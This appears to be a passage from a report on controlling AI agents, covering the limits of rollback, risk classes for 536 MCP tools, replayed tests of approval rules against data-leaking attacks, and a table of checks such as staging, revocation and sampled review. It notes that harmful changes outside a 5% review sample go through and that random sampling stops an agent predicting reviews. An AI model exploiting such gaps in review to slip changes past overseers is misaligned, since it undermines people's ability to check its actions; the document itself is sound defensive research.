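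*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always restore an agent's earlier context by cutting off the latest text, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. Restoring the context alone can make matters worse, because an agent with no record of sending a message may send it again.

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever restores it can do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

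They classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in the lowest class, for tools that only read, and 115, more than half of the rest, in the highest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 of the other 73 moved to a more severe class.

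Undoing an action can also rely on outdated information. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. A merge kept the colleague's edits when the agent and the colleague had changed separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so anyone who simply compared the two states would have concluded that the recovery had succeeded.

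Restoring a saved copy can't reverse a disclosure. If an agent sends a customer list to the wrong address, the company can cancel the agent's access and delete its own copy of the message, but the recipient still knows what the message contained. Zhou and Zhang likewise note that revocation can block future reads but can't recall information that has already reached somebody.

Such actions have to be checked before they happen. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under a rule that requires approval whenever an agent that has read data tries to send something to a destination not on an approved list. The rule would have paused all 29 harmful actions that they could identify from successful attacks. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes, would have paused 18. The first rule caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data.

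In a replay of 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule. That is still about three requests for every two runs, and a replay can't show whether people would have read the requests carefully or refused the harmful ones.

### Which checks each method helps

| Method | Checks it helps most | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Record of changes | Approval of a tool, evaluation of a version | Shows when somebody should approve or test again |
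| Expiry and revocation | Approval of a permission | Limits how long an outdated approval can last |
| Safety margin | Check before an action, where the fastest possible change is known | Sets the latest safe time for the next check |
| Commit only if unchanged | Check before an action | Stops the action if the checked record or condition has changed |
| Staging and rollback | Check before an action, review of sampled activity | Gives people time to stop or repair an effect |

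These methods help evaluations the least. The company with the coding agent can record when its vendor changes the model and set its spring trial to expire after three months. The engineers then know when to test again, but neither measure keeps the agent's behaviour the same in the meantime. A conditional commit can't do so either, because a version number only identifies a model and can't be used to predict how it will behave with new notes or a different prompt.

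When reviewers read only a sample of an agent's staged changes, staging can stop only the harmful changes in that sample. If they read 5% and the software accepts the rest automatically, a harmful change outside the sample takes effect just as it would without staging. Choosing the sample at random stops the agent from predicting which changes reviewers will read, but doesn't catch harmful changes in the other 95%. Keeping saved copies for several weeks would help more with those, since the company could still restore a deleted file when somebody notices it is missing.
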